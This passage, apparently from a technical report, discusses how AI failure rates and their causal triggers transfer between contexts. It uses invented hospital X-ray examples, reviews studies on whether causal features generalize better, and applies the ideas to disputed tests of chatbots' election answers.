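Keeping only the links found by both approaches is also correct with unlimited data, and it can handle longer loops. But it requires more tests, and the number of possible contexts doubles with every yes-or-no context variable, so ten such variables give 1,024.

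### Contexts that nobody has labelled

Sometimes an analyst doesn't know that the context has changed, perhaps because a supplier updated the software without telling anyone. Suppose a hospital turns on an image-sharpening program halfway through the year and doesn't record the date, and its failure rates change from those of Hospital 1 to those of Hospital 6. If the records are unordered, the whole year's data match the pooled column above, with failure rates of 0.175 and 0.05. A hospital where blur had a moderate effect all year would produce the same table.

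Rabel and Runge prove that no method can solve this problem in general from unordered data. Their method therefore assumes that contexts persist, as when a software version stays in use for months or neighbouring places share a climate. It divides the data into blocks, such as weeks, and measures how strongly two variables depend on each other in each block. It then classifies the variables as independent throughout, dependent throughout, or dependent in some periods and independent in others.

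The method first treats the third result as dependence and learns the union graph. It then identifies which combinations of the changing links occur in the data and learns a graph for each one. Two rounds are usually enough.

An alternative is to divide the data into periods first and then learn a graph for each. Rabel and Runge object that the division will contain mistakes, and that with more data the independence tests become sensitive enough to be affected by them. In their simulations, this approach did substantially worse on large datasets. It also has to handle many combinations at once, since five links that change independently can produce 32 graphs.

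The experiments used only linear models of continuous variables. The method also looks for arrows that appear or disappear rather than changes in their strength, so it would classify a rise from 0.30 to 0.50 in the failure rate on blurred images as dependence throughout. It could easily miss a context that lasted less than one block.

### When people adapt to the system

A graph can also change because people respond to the system's failures. Once staff at Hospital 2 learn that the software often misreads blurred images, they may start retaking them. Blur causes failures, and failures would then reduce blur, so a graph without dates would contain a loop. Adding dates removes the loop, because failures in March affect blur in April. Günther and colleagues describe climate feedback in the same way, but they leave time series to future work.

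Before this feedback, 60% of Hospital 2's images were blurred and its failure rate was 0.20. If staff retake images until only 20% are blurred, the rate falls to 0.10. But if the second reader comes to trust the software and stops checking, the failure rate on blurred images could rise to 0.50, bringing the overall rate to 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. Both outcomes are consistent with the same initial data, so a forecast made before deployment can't distinguish them.

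Feedback can also create selection bias. Suppose a chatbot fails 30% of the time on the tasks of half its users and 5% on those of the other half, and everyone leaves after their first failure. The failure rate starts at 17.5%. After ten tasks, only 3% of the first group and 60% of the second remain, and the failure rate among them is about 6%, even though the chatbot hasn't improved. A developer who studied only long-standing users would greatly underestimate how often it will fail for new customers.

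### Contexts that record different variables

One hospital may record "movement blur" and "detector blur" separately, while another records only "blurred". *Causal abstraction* is the theory of when a coarse causal model can stand in for a detailed one. Felekis and colleagues use a definition with one rule that translates detailed values into coarse ones and another that matches each intervention in the detailed model to one in the coarse model. The translation is exact if, for every intervention under consideration, intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same distribution as making the matching intervention in the coarse model.

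In the earlier example, the software fails on 40% of images with movement blur and 20% of those with detector blur. The effect of blurring an image therefore depends on the type of blur, so no exact translation can include the intervention "make this image blurred". If a blurred image is retaken until it is sharp, the failure rate is 5% whatever caused the original blur. The coarse label "blurred" is therefore enough to decide whether to retake images, but not to predict what more blur would do.

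If 40% of the target's images are blurred and nobody knows why, the forecast ranges from 0.11 (0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05) to 0.19 (0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.05).

Being able to convert one hospital's records so that they resemble another's is not, by itself, evidence that the hospitals work in the same way. Felekis and colleagues prove that a conversion with some randomness can always match one distribution to another. In the simplest case, the conversion ignores each source record and draws a random record from the target. A match is informative only if the same conversion also works for interventions. Even when no single conversion does, some individual forecasts may still transfer.

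The method for calculating intervals described earlier assumes that the source and target have the same variables and the same arrows, so it doesn't solve the problem of mismatched records. The definition of abstraction does help to state that problem precisely.

### Are causal laws local?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has a more general objection to applying causal knowledge from one place to another. Cartwright and Efstathiou, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, observe that putting a pound coin into a British vending machine causes a bag of crisps to drop, while putting one into a similar-looking American machine jams it. A causal law depends on the structure that produces it, so testing the law only where that structure stays the same doesn't show that it will hold elsewhere. On this view, finding the same trigger in five hospitals with the same review process doesn't show that it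 will cause the failure in a hospital with a different process.

They add that a cause can raise the probability of an effect in one arrangement of other factors and not in another, so a finding in the first does not logically imply the same finding in the second. The argument also applies to changes over time, so a hospital has the same reason to doubt that its results will last as to doubt that they apply elsewhere. In *Modularity*, Cartwright extends the point to research methods, which may work for one causal system and fail for another.

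Cartwright thinks that *capacities* transfer better than causal laws. A magnet always attracts an earring stuck between floorboards, but whether the earring moves depends on what is holding it. *When randomization is not enough* (2026) applies this idea to beta-blockers, heart drugs whose trial results have diverged. According to the article, the drugs' physiological effects are stable, but their benefit to patients depends on the population and the healthcare system. Similarly, unchanged X-ray software has the same tendency to misread certain blurred images everywhere, but a sharpening program or second reader can prevent that tendency from producing a recorded failure.

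Pearl (2018) offers one reply in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a response to an article by Angus Deaton and Cartwright, who had objected that transporting a result requires "a complete and correct specification of the causal structure". Pearl answers that researchers need to know how the two populations differ, and they may know this well even if they know little about why people in either population receive a treatment. He also appeals to the completeness proofs described earlier. If the theory shows that an assumption is necessary, any other method must either make the same assumption or replace it with another.

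Local graphs can also share parts. Hospital 6's sharpening program changes how failures arise but not how scanners blur images, so blur rates from another hospital may still apply. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations*, a review, describes a 2021 study by Cinelli and Pearl that estimates an effect when only some of the mechanisms match. The study used trials of vitamin A and child mortality in Indonesia and Nepal, and it required extra assumptions about how the factors that affect the outcome combine. CAMEO's results on computer hardware also support reusing only the shared parts, since reusing part of a graph worked much better than reusing all of it.

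A selection diagram can accommodate a target that lacks one of the diagram's arrows. An arrow from context into failure allows the target to have any failure mechanism, including one in which blur has no effect. The diagram gives a wrong answer when the target has an arrow that the diagram lacks, or one that points the other way.

An analyst can't use completeness proofs to check whether that has happened, because the proofs assume the diagram is correct, so Cartwright's objection still has force. The objection seems less damaging for AI systems than for economies, since engineers can inspect the software and often the steps around it, though they know less about what users and staff will do.

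### What can be checked before deployment

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask staff to describe every step from input to recorded failure | A review or sharpening step that exists in only one context | Informal habits that staff don't mention |
| Ask how the source sites and cases entered the data | Selection based on good results or on complaints | How the system performs at the sites left out |
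| Compare the links among inputs in the source and target | A new, missing or reversed arrow between inputs, such as scanner type and blur | Any change in the arrows into failure |
| Compare the range of each trigger | Effects that the target's own data can't show | Whether the mechanism has changed |
| Give the system blurred images or long conversations on purpose | Whether the trigger still affects the system's response | What users and reviewers will do with the response |
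| Label a sample of results from a trial in the target | A large change in the arrows into failure | Small changes and rare triggers |

The last check needs only about 35 blurred and 35 sharp images from the target to give a hospital an 80% chance of detecting an effect of blur as large as Hospital 1's. If it finds no effect, the arrow may be missing or much weaker than at Hospital 1, and the hospital should label more images before relying on the source's failure rates.

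More data from the same sources won't show whether the target has a different causal graph, and the overall failure rate can be the same in both even if it does. A short trial can miss feedback because people haven't had time to adapt to the system. The hospital would have to label a new sample some months after deployment to find out whether blur still has the same effect.

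## Whether causal features hold up better in real tabular data

If causes keep their effects in a new context and other correlations often don't, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should lose less accuracy when applied there. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks, such as predicting who has diabetes, who is unemployed and who will die in hospital. In all 16, models that used every available feature did at least as well as models that used only causes, in both the training context and the new one.

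### Sixteen tasks, with the causes chosen by hand

The data come from surveys, hospital records and education records, and each dataset covers several contexts, such as regions or racial groups. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

- A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it.
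- The *arguably causal* features are the causal ones plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome and not a cause.

Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, four are causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

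For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks. They picked the model that did best on held-out data from the source contexts, then measured its accuracy in the target. They trained 42,000 models for the main results and another 460,000 for the robustness checks.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in source and target, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
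| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal ones in both, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models using causal features mostly predicted the commonest outcome for everyone | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causes improved accuracy in the target | 5 of 5 |

Accuracy fell less with causal features on only one task, hospital mortality, where the model just predicted the most common outcome. The last row is surprising because models that used only anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess in the source, and did extremely badly in the target on two of the five tasks.

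Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying a few features as causal or non-causal could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset clearly beat the full feature set. The exceptions all came from a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where accuracy in the target domain improved without the feature for the skill being tested. That feature is almost certainly a cause, so the exceptions don't support the case for causal features.

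The causal sets are very small, however. In the hospital mortality task, only five of 7,491 features count as causal. In theory, a model is guaranteed to be stable only if it has all the causal parents, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict rule may leave some out. The arguably causal sets should contain more of the parents, but in seven of the 16 tasks they include over 80% of all the features, so comparing them with the full set reveals little. The fall in accuracy was indistinguishable between these two sets in 15 tasks. The study is therefore strong evidence against using only a handful of clearly causal features, but weaker evidence about using a complete set of causes.

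### A stable cause can be a poor predictor

A model can predict badly from a cause even when the cause's effect never changes. In the invented hospital example, suppose an analyst trains a model at Hospital 1 to predict from blur alone which X-rays the software will get wrong. Blurred images fail 30% of the time, which is less than half, so the model predicts "no failure" for every image. Blur has the same effect at both hospitals, but the model is right 90% of the time at Hospital 1 and 80% at Hospital 2, and it never identifies a failure.

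Staff file the correction slips described earlier for 80% of failures and 2% of correct results. A slip is an effect of failure, and a model that also has slips as an input predicts a failure whenever there is a slip.

| Features | Accuracy, Hospital 1 | Accuracy, Hospital 2 | Accuracy, Hospital 2 if staff file slips for only 40% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 90.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Blur and slip | 96.2% | 94.4% | 86.4% |

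Nastl and Hardt found this pattern. The model with the anti-causal feature is more accurate in both places and loses less accuracy when it moves. It is still more accurate even in the last column, where the filing habits have changed.

But the first model is better for forecasting a hospital's failure rate. In the last column's hospital, 20% of images fail. The first model's probabilities average exactly 20%, while the second model's average 13% because it is based on a higher rate of slips per failure. The hospital also can't learn from the slips how to prevent failures, since filing fewer of them would leave the software just as error-prone.

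Nastl and Hardt measured how often a model predicts the right outcome. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a failure trigger will still raise the probability of failure, and by how much. A hospital that wants to flag suspicious results should use every feature it has, but to forecast a failure rate or choose a repair, it needs the features whose effects stay the same.

Diabetes and unemployment also differ from AI failures because they result from biological and social processes that may vary from place to place, whereas an AI X-ray reader's failures depend partly on software that is the same everywhere. A more direct test would record a fixed model's errors in several contexts and check whether the triggers found in some contexts have the same effect in the others.

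### When all features should win

The mathematical argument for causal features is that a model based on the outcome's causal parents has the lowest possible worst-case error if the mechanism that produces the outcome never changes but the features may change in any way. Real shifts may be much milder. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy in a new context only after a strong shift.

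The slips give an idea of how strong the shift must be. At Hospital 2's failure rate, the model that uses the slips predicts less accurately than the model without them only if staff file slips for correct results more than a quarter as often as for failures. In the original hospitals, staff file them for correct results one-fortieth as often as for failures.

Nastl and Hardt also suggest a simple reason why using all features might work best. If contexts differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best prediction for each combination is the same everywhere. A flexible model trained on enough data will come close to it, and removing features can only discard information. For the best prediction to stay the same, the probability of the outcome given all the features, P(Y | X), only has to stay on the same side of one half, so it could rise from 0.30 to 0.46 without changing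 any prediction. A study that counts correct predictions would miss this change, even though the number of failures would rise by about half.

### What the discovery algorithms found

Nastl and Hardt also ran three causal discovery algorithms on the same data to test whether the algorithms could find causes without human help. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in one of six tasks. PC did so in four of 14 tasks, and FCI in one of 14.

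When the algorithms did identify causes, they identified very few, and some were wrong. For unemployment, PC selected occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year. Occupation plausibly affects unemployment, but working fewer weeks is surely a result of it. Models that used the features the algorithms selected never did better than models that used the arguably causal features.

As the two-hospital test showed, an empty output doesn't mean that the outcome has no stable causes. Still, these algorithms will probably give no answer most of the time when applied to an ordinary table of records. Results were better in the robot experiments, but there the engineers could set the possible causes at random.

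### Hidden common causes

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer an explanation for the results of Nastl and Hardt. They argue that hidden common causes vary between contexts, so P(Y | X) changes even when every true mechanism stays fixed. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) states the reason in a formula, which for a hidden variable U with a few possible values is

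P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, u) × P(u | X)

The first factor can be the same everywhere while the second changes.

Severity of illness can affect the failure rate on blurred images in this way. Suppose that nobody records severity, and that at every hospital, 60% of images from severely ill patients are blurred, compared with 20% of images from other patients. The software fails on 50% of the blurred images from severely ill patients and 10% of those from other patients.

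| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, among all patients | 25% | 75% |
| Blurred images | 30% | 50% |
| Severely ill, among patients with blurred images | 50% | 90% |
| Failure among blurred images | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Only the mix of patients differs, but a test would show an arrow from context to failure. Invariant causal prediction would reject blur as an invariant set, although blur could still cause failure.

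A hidden common cause can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data. Their equations include

X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise

where U is hidden. Its average is −2 in one source context and 2 in the other. Suppose that U and both noise terms have a variance of 1 within each context. Then Y rises by about 0.45 for each unit of X within either context. But the context with the higher U has a higher average X (0.6 compared with −0.6) and a much lower average Y (−3.4 compared with 3.4). A straight line fitted to the pooled data therefore slopes downwards, by about 1.07 per unit of X.

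In a target context where U averages 4, X averages 1.2 and Y averages −6.8. The pooled line predicts −1.3 there. A line with a slope of 1, the true direct effect of X, predicts 1.2, which is even further off. Knowing the direct effect of X isn't enough to predict Y, because most of the change in Y comes from U. Reddy and colleagues report that invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed for new contexts also learned the wrong direction.

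### Why extra features can help

One remedy is to give the model some information about the context. In the simulated example, a regression that uses both X and the context's average X gets the direction right, and its average prediction for the target, −6.8, is exactly correct. The context's average X stands in for its average U. It does so perfectly here only because every relationship is linear, and it can't show how U varies between individuals in the same context.

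A *proxy*, a recorded feature that depends on the hidden cause, can supply that information. Reddy and colleagues added up to 20 proxies to their simulated data, and prediction error fell as the number grew. It also fell when they made a single proxy less noisy.

At the hospitals, arrival by ambulance could be a proxy for severity. Suppose 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of others arrive that way, whether or not their images are blurred. At Hospital A, the failure rate on blurred images is then 0.42 for ambulance patients and 0.18 for the rest. Ambulance patients account for 74% of Hospital B's blurred images, so the forecast for those images is 0.74 × 0.42 + 0.26 × 0.18 = 0.36. This is closer to the true rate of 0.46 than the forecast of 0.30 from blur alone. If 95% of severely ill patients and 5% of others arrived by ambulance, the forecast would be 0.43.

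Ambulances don't cause failures, so strict causal selection would leave this feature out. Extra features may have helped in the 16 tasks because many of them could also be proxies for something nobody recorded.

However, a proxy is useful only if it depends on the hidden cause in the same way in both contexts. If ambulances don't serve Hospital B, every patient there looks like a mild case and the forecast drops to 0.18, which is less accurate than a forecast that ignores the proxy. An analyst should check how each hospital produces the proxy before relying on it.

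A more ambitious approach trains a separate predictor for each value of the hidden cause and combines them. Reddy and colleagues attribute this approach to the earlier paper on unobserved confounders. It requires proxies with a limited number of possible values, and every value the hidden cause takes in the target must also occur in the sources.

Reddy and colleagues also present a general theorem in support of learning context-specific relationships, but its proof has a gap. It uses *mutual information*, written I, which measures how strongly two variables are related. With E for the context, the proof for features that cause the outcome relies on two inequalities:

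I(X; E | Y) ≥ I(X; E) and I(Y; E | X) ≤ I(Y; E)

For any three variables, though, I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E) = I(Y; E | X) − I(Y; E). The first inequality makes this difference zero or more, and the second makes it zero or less, so both can hold only when it is zero. The theorem covers only that special case, not hidden common causes in general. The examples above don't depend on the theorem.

### How often P(Y | X) changes

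In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind of distribution shift in the tabular data they studied. Reddy and colleagues write that Liu, Wang and colleagues also suggested collecting extra features that make P(Y | X) more stable.

Reddy and colleagues looked for such changes in eight of the datasets that Nastl and Hardt used, including those on income, diabetes and hospital readmission. They estimated how strongly the context was related to the features, to the outcome, to the features given the outcome, and to the outcome given the features. All four estimates were significantly above zero in every dataset, so P(Y | X) seemed to change in each.

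The estimated sizes can't be right, because a yes-or-no outcome can share at most 1 bit of information with anything, and the estimates for the change in P(Y | X) were between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven datasets. Applying the identity above to the other three measurements gives estimates of about 0.02 for unemployment, 0.06 for diabetes and 0.42 for public health coverage. These figures are also rough, since they come from the same estimation method. The significance tests are little help because they compared random subsets of the same data, so any bias in the method would affect all of them.

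Even a reliable measurement of change in P(Y | X) wouldn't show that a hidden common cause was responsible. Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suggest hidden causes for each dataset, and it gave plausible ones such as local economic conditions. But they also point out that American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. This difference in the mechanism itself would alter P(Y | X) even if analysts had recorded everything about each household.

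Data from many contexts may help tell the two explanations apart. A hidden common cause should make several mechanisms seem to change together, as the blur rate and the failure rate on blurred images both seem to between Hospitals A and B, whereas a new eligibility rule or a missing second reader would change only one mechanism.

It seems safe to conclude that P(Y | X) usually changes at least a little. The earlier evidence from skin photographs and repeated psychology experiments also supports this. It is much less clear how large the changes typically are.

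Reddy and colleagues also compared accuracy across the three sets of features. The table shows averages over their datasets for three kinds of model.

| Model | Set of features | Accuracy, source | Accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| | Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| | All | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | Causal | 80.5% | 69.7% |
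| | Arguably causal | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| | All | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Causal | 67.9% | 61.2% |
| | Arguably causal | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| | All | 71.2% | 64.9% |

For the decision trees, most of the gain in target accuracy comes from adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones. Adding the remaining features gains only 0.3 points, and it slightly reduces the neural network's accuracy. This suggests that missing causes account for much of the strict causal sets' lower accuracy, and that clearly non-causal features added little on average.

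The poor results for invariant risk minimisation are weaker evidence against invariant features than they seem, because a method that can't learn the source data isn't a fair test of them. In a separate experiment with tuned settings, it averaged 43% accuracy on the diabetes data in both source and target, worse than random guessing, and its results varied greatly between runs. Nastl and Hardt also found that, in the eight tasks where they could run methods of this kind, these methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

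### Using causes as a guide

Some later studies report better results for causal methods. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds new features from a table's columns, for example by multiplying or dividing two of them. The program first learns a causal graph and sorts the columns into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three learning agents then choose which groups to combine and how, and they earn a larger reward when an improvement comes from likely causes. They can still use the other columns throughout.

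Malarkkan and colleagues tested CAFE on American census data, comparing it with the original columns and with GRFG, a similar program that doesn't use a causal graph. The table shows the share of each method's F1 score that remained after the move to the target data, with the target score in brackets.

| Task and move | Original columns | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 84.8% (0.69) | 77.9% (0.63) | 92.2% (0.74) |
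| Employment, California to Texas | 82.3% (0.67) | 52.2% (0.39) | 95.2% (0.76) |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 86.8% (0.60) | 49.0% (0.37) | 91.4% (0.72) |

CAFE kept more of its performance in all three cases and also had the highest score in the target. This doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, who tested the effect of discarding every column except the causes, because CAFE keeps all the columns and uses the graph to decide where to search. Its advantage over the original columns could also come partly from useful new features, so a fuller test would compare it with a version that uses random groups under the same three shifts.

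Malarkkan and colleagues compared grouping columns by causal role with grouping them by correlation, but without a shift. Causal grouping improved performance by 5–12% over random groups of the same size, and correlation grouping improved it by 2–6%. The causal graph therefore seems to contribute something beyond correlation.

But the results depend heavily on how the program learns the graph. When Malarkkan and colleagues switched to a faster discovery algorithm, CAFE's score fell on all eight datasets, by up to 17%. On seven of the eight, the new score was lower than the one they report for GRFG in their main comparison. Users who can't check the graph won't know in advance which result to expect.

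The stress tests also show where CAFE's advantage ends. In simulated data with known causes, CAFE's lead over GRFG was 4.3% when one true cause was hidden and 1.2% when three were hidden. When the mechanism that produces the outcome was changed, CAFE kept its advantage for small and moderate changes but lost it for the largest. These results match the theory's predictions and suggest that a causal graph is least useful when the main problem is a hidden variable or a changed mechanism.

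*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) selects features for stability rather than by an expert's judgment of which ones are causes. Its method searches for sets of features that give a low average error and similar errors in every source context. The paper reports that on both simulated and real tables, these sets predicted better in new contexts than sets from competing methods. Nastl and Hardt's random subsets don't rule this out, because 25 features have about 33 million subsets and a guided search could find a rare good one. Still, a set with similar errors across contexts may include effects and proxies as well as causes, so its success wouldn't show that causes transfer best.

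*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model, cDEEP, that uses only variables treated as direct causes. After training on patients aged 75 or younger, it predicted outcomes for older patients with high accuracy. In Nastl and Hardt's hospital mortality task, by contrast, a model using five causal features predicted the same outcome for everyone. Much of the difference may come from how researchers choose the causes and how many they include.

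### One table may need several kinds of invariance

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, suggest another reason why invariance-based methods perform worse than hoped. Different causal structures require different kinds of stability, and a method that enforces the wrong kind discards useful information. In their hospital example, symptoms are effects of a disease, biomarkers share a genetic cause with the diagnosis, and vital signs respond to both the disease and its unrecorded severity.

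The two original hospitals show the conflict. The failure rate on blurred images is 30% at both, but the share of failures with blurred images rises from 60% at the first to 90% at the second. Staff file correction slips for 80% of failures at both hospitals, but the share of slips that belong to real failures rises from 82% to 91%. A method that looks at one feature at a time and keeps only those with a constant probability of failure would keep blur and reject the slip. A method that requires each feature to be equally common among failures everywhere would keep the slip and reject blur.

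Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly the data violate each of three kinds of invariance and gives more weight to the one that a useful predictor can satisfy. It identified the correct structure in simulated and partly simulated data, and it did well on several image datasets. It assumes that one of three structures is correct and that the source contexts vary enough to distinguish them. Real tables like the diabetes data may mix several structures, so an analyst would still have to consider each column.

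## Applying the method to language models

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI products answer common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The share was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

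Anthropic questioned the result, as NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Part of the test used the developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model, and Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a failure rate transfers from the developer interface (the source context) to the web interface (the target).

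Experts who tested five models on election questions in January 2024 used developer interfaces, and wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

### Drawing the graph and settling the dispute

In the causal graph, several variables affect the answer, and the answer and the grading standard together determine whether there is a failure. The interface could have a context arrow into any of these variables:

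| Variable | How the interfaces may differ | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (hidden instructions that precede the user's question) | The web version may have instructions that the developer interface lacks | Send the same instructions through both |
| Search tool | One interface may look up current rules more often | Force search on or off |
| Safeguards | The web version may filter answers or add official voting information | Ask the company to switch them on and off |
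| User wording | Testers send single questions, while users add details and follow up | Send the same questions through both, then repeat with real conversations |

To find out whether the interface matters, the testers could send the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, using the same model version and location. Graders should not know which interface an answer came from. If about a third of the answers are wrong on each interface, the testers would need roughly 680 independent answers per interface to estimate the difference to within five percentage points. With 100 per interface, the margin is 13 points, so the interfaces could differ substantially even if their results look "comparable".

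If the rates do differ, the next step is to test all eight combinations of changing or keeping the system prompt, the search tool and the safeguards. Changing only one at a time could miss a joint effect. For example, an instruction to look up every voting deadline does nothing when search is off.

The two sides may also mean different things by failure. A safeguard that links to an official voting site doesn't correct a wrong answer, but it may stop a voter from acting on that answer. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as pointing people to reliable sources. Gardner separately counted the answers that could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step, and these were only 5.9% of the total. The two interfaces could therefore give wrong answers equally often but mislead different shares of voters.

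Neither test would give the failure rate for real users unless its questions matched the ones they ask. The nonprofit's testers took their questions from common Google searches. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 0.51% of American conversations in its consumer app were about elections or voting. On Election Day, the share was more than 5%. If the failure rate stays constant, a tenfold rise in such conversations means ten times as many failures, but the rate will change if people ask different kinds of questions as the election approaches.

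Another 2026 test shows how easily the interface can be confused with other causes. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models on election questions in ten states. They used developer interfaces for five models and Meta's consumer chatbot for the sixth, because Meta offered no comparable developer access. Meta's model was the least accurate in English, but because it was also the only one tested through a consumer chatbot, the data can't show whether the model or the interface was responsible. The researchers warn that Meta's results are not directly comparable with the others.

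### Turning conversations into variables

A chatbot's records are text, so somebody has to decide on the variables before any test of invariance can begin.

The simplest approach is to define features of each conversation by hand, such as the language of the question or whether it concerns a voting rule that changed recently. People or another language model can then label the conversations. A possible trigger has to be a feature of what the system receives, because features of the answer appear only after the trigger has acted. For example, missing citations may be a useful warning sign, but whatever made the model skip its search may have caused both the missing citations and the failure.

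Algorithms can also learn features from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* presents a method that searches the activations, without labelled examples, for directions that must change before the model behaves differently. This could reveal triggers that nobody thought to record, though someone still has to work out what each direction means.

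*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) includes a case study of news stories, fairy tales and plain texts written by language models. The researchers treated the three styles as contexts and tried to recover each story's background, condition and ending as causal variables. They assumed that the numbers representing a story are a linear transformation of these three variables. The method doesn't label the variables it learns, so the researchers had to match them to the named parts afterwards. The study doesn't examine failures.

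The failure variable also needs a definition. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections contained at least one factual error in a study by the company Forum AI. Gardner reported a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all questions. The studies used different questions, chatbots and grading rules, so comparing these figures cannot show whether a failure transferred.

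### Imperfect judges and changing versions

A judge that makes more mistakes in one context than in another can create a false context arrow into failure. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong in both English and Spanish. A judge catches 90% of the wrong answers in each language, but also flags 5% of the correct English answers and 15% of the correct Spanish ones. It will report these failure rates:

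- English: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135
- Spanish: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.225

Collecting more answers would only make the false difference look more certain. The correction for language-model ratings described earlier can help if people label enough answers in each language to estimate the judge's errors in that language.

De la Fuente and colleagues took some precautions against this. For ordinary voter questions, a language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then graded the answers. The analysts also compared side by side 300 answers from the cases where the English and Spanish grades differed most. For questions built around false claims, a language model graded the answers and analysts checked 5% of its grades. They put its accuracy between 92% and 100%, but 5% of 600 answers is only 30, too few to tell whether it graded one language better than the other.

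The system under test can also change during a study. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI began replacing its written answers with lists of links in about February 2026, and did so more for election questions than for some other topics. Pooling answers from before and after the change would mix two systems with different failure mechanisms.

A finding can also go out of date between the test and the election. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers in June. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that ChatGPT now had direct access to voting information compiled with state and local officials. If the developer interface lacked this information, the change also created a new difference between the interfaces.

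Evaluators should record the date, model version and settings with every answer, and treat a new version as a new context. They can also resend a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. If the failure rate changes more than it does between runs on the same day, the old results may no longer apply.

Undocumented choices in prompts and other settings can also change a model's accuracy by up to 70%, according to BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, a project on evaluation methods. Two tests of the same model can therefore give very different results even when nothing about the users has changed.

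### Editing prompts at random

Language models are much easier to study than hospitals in one respect. An evaluator can decide at random whether to include a suspected trigger in each question, just as the engineers chose robot settings at random. The difference between the failure rates with and without the trigger then estimates its average effect on those questions.

The answers about Utah's ballots suggest that the breadth of a question may be a trigger worth testing. Voters there should write four identification digits on a mail ballot, but officials can use the signature instead if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers explained this alternative. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained the alternative.

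The questions also differed in other ways, so this was not a randomised experiment. An evaluator could run one by writing many broad questions and adding "What if I leave out the ID digits?" to a random half of them. If the added question makes the answers more complete, the model can produce the information but often omits it when nobody asks.

Text edits rarely change only one thing. Adding a sentence also lengthens the prompt, and a translation may use more or less common words than the original. To separate these effects, evaluators can compare several versions of the same edit, along with a control that adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

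Randomising a prompt doesn't randomise the context. Suppose that, on the developer interface, indirect wording raises the failure rate from 10% to 30% when search is off, but only from 10% to 12% when search is on. If the web version searches for 90% of indirect questions, the forecast failure rate for those questions is

0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.138

An evaluator who tested only with search off would have forecast 0.30. Even the better forecast relies on the assumptions that any searches the web version skips are not mainly on harder questions, and that the system prompt and safeguards don't change the effect of the wording. Repeating the randomised edit on the web version would test the forecast directly.

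### Failures across languages and states

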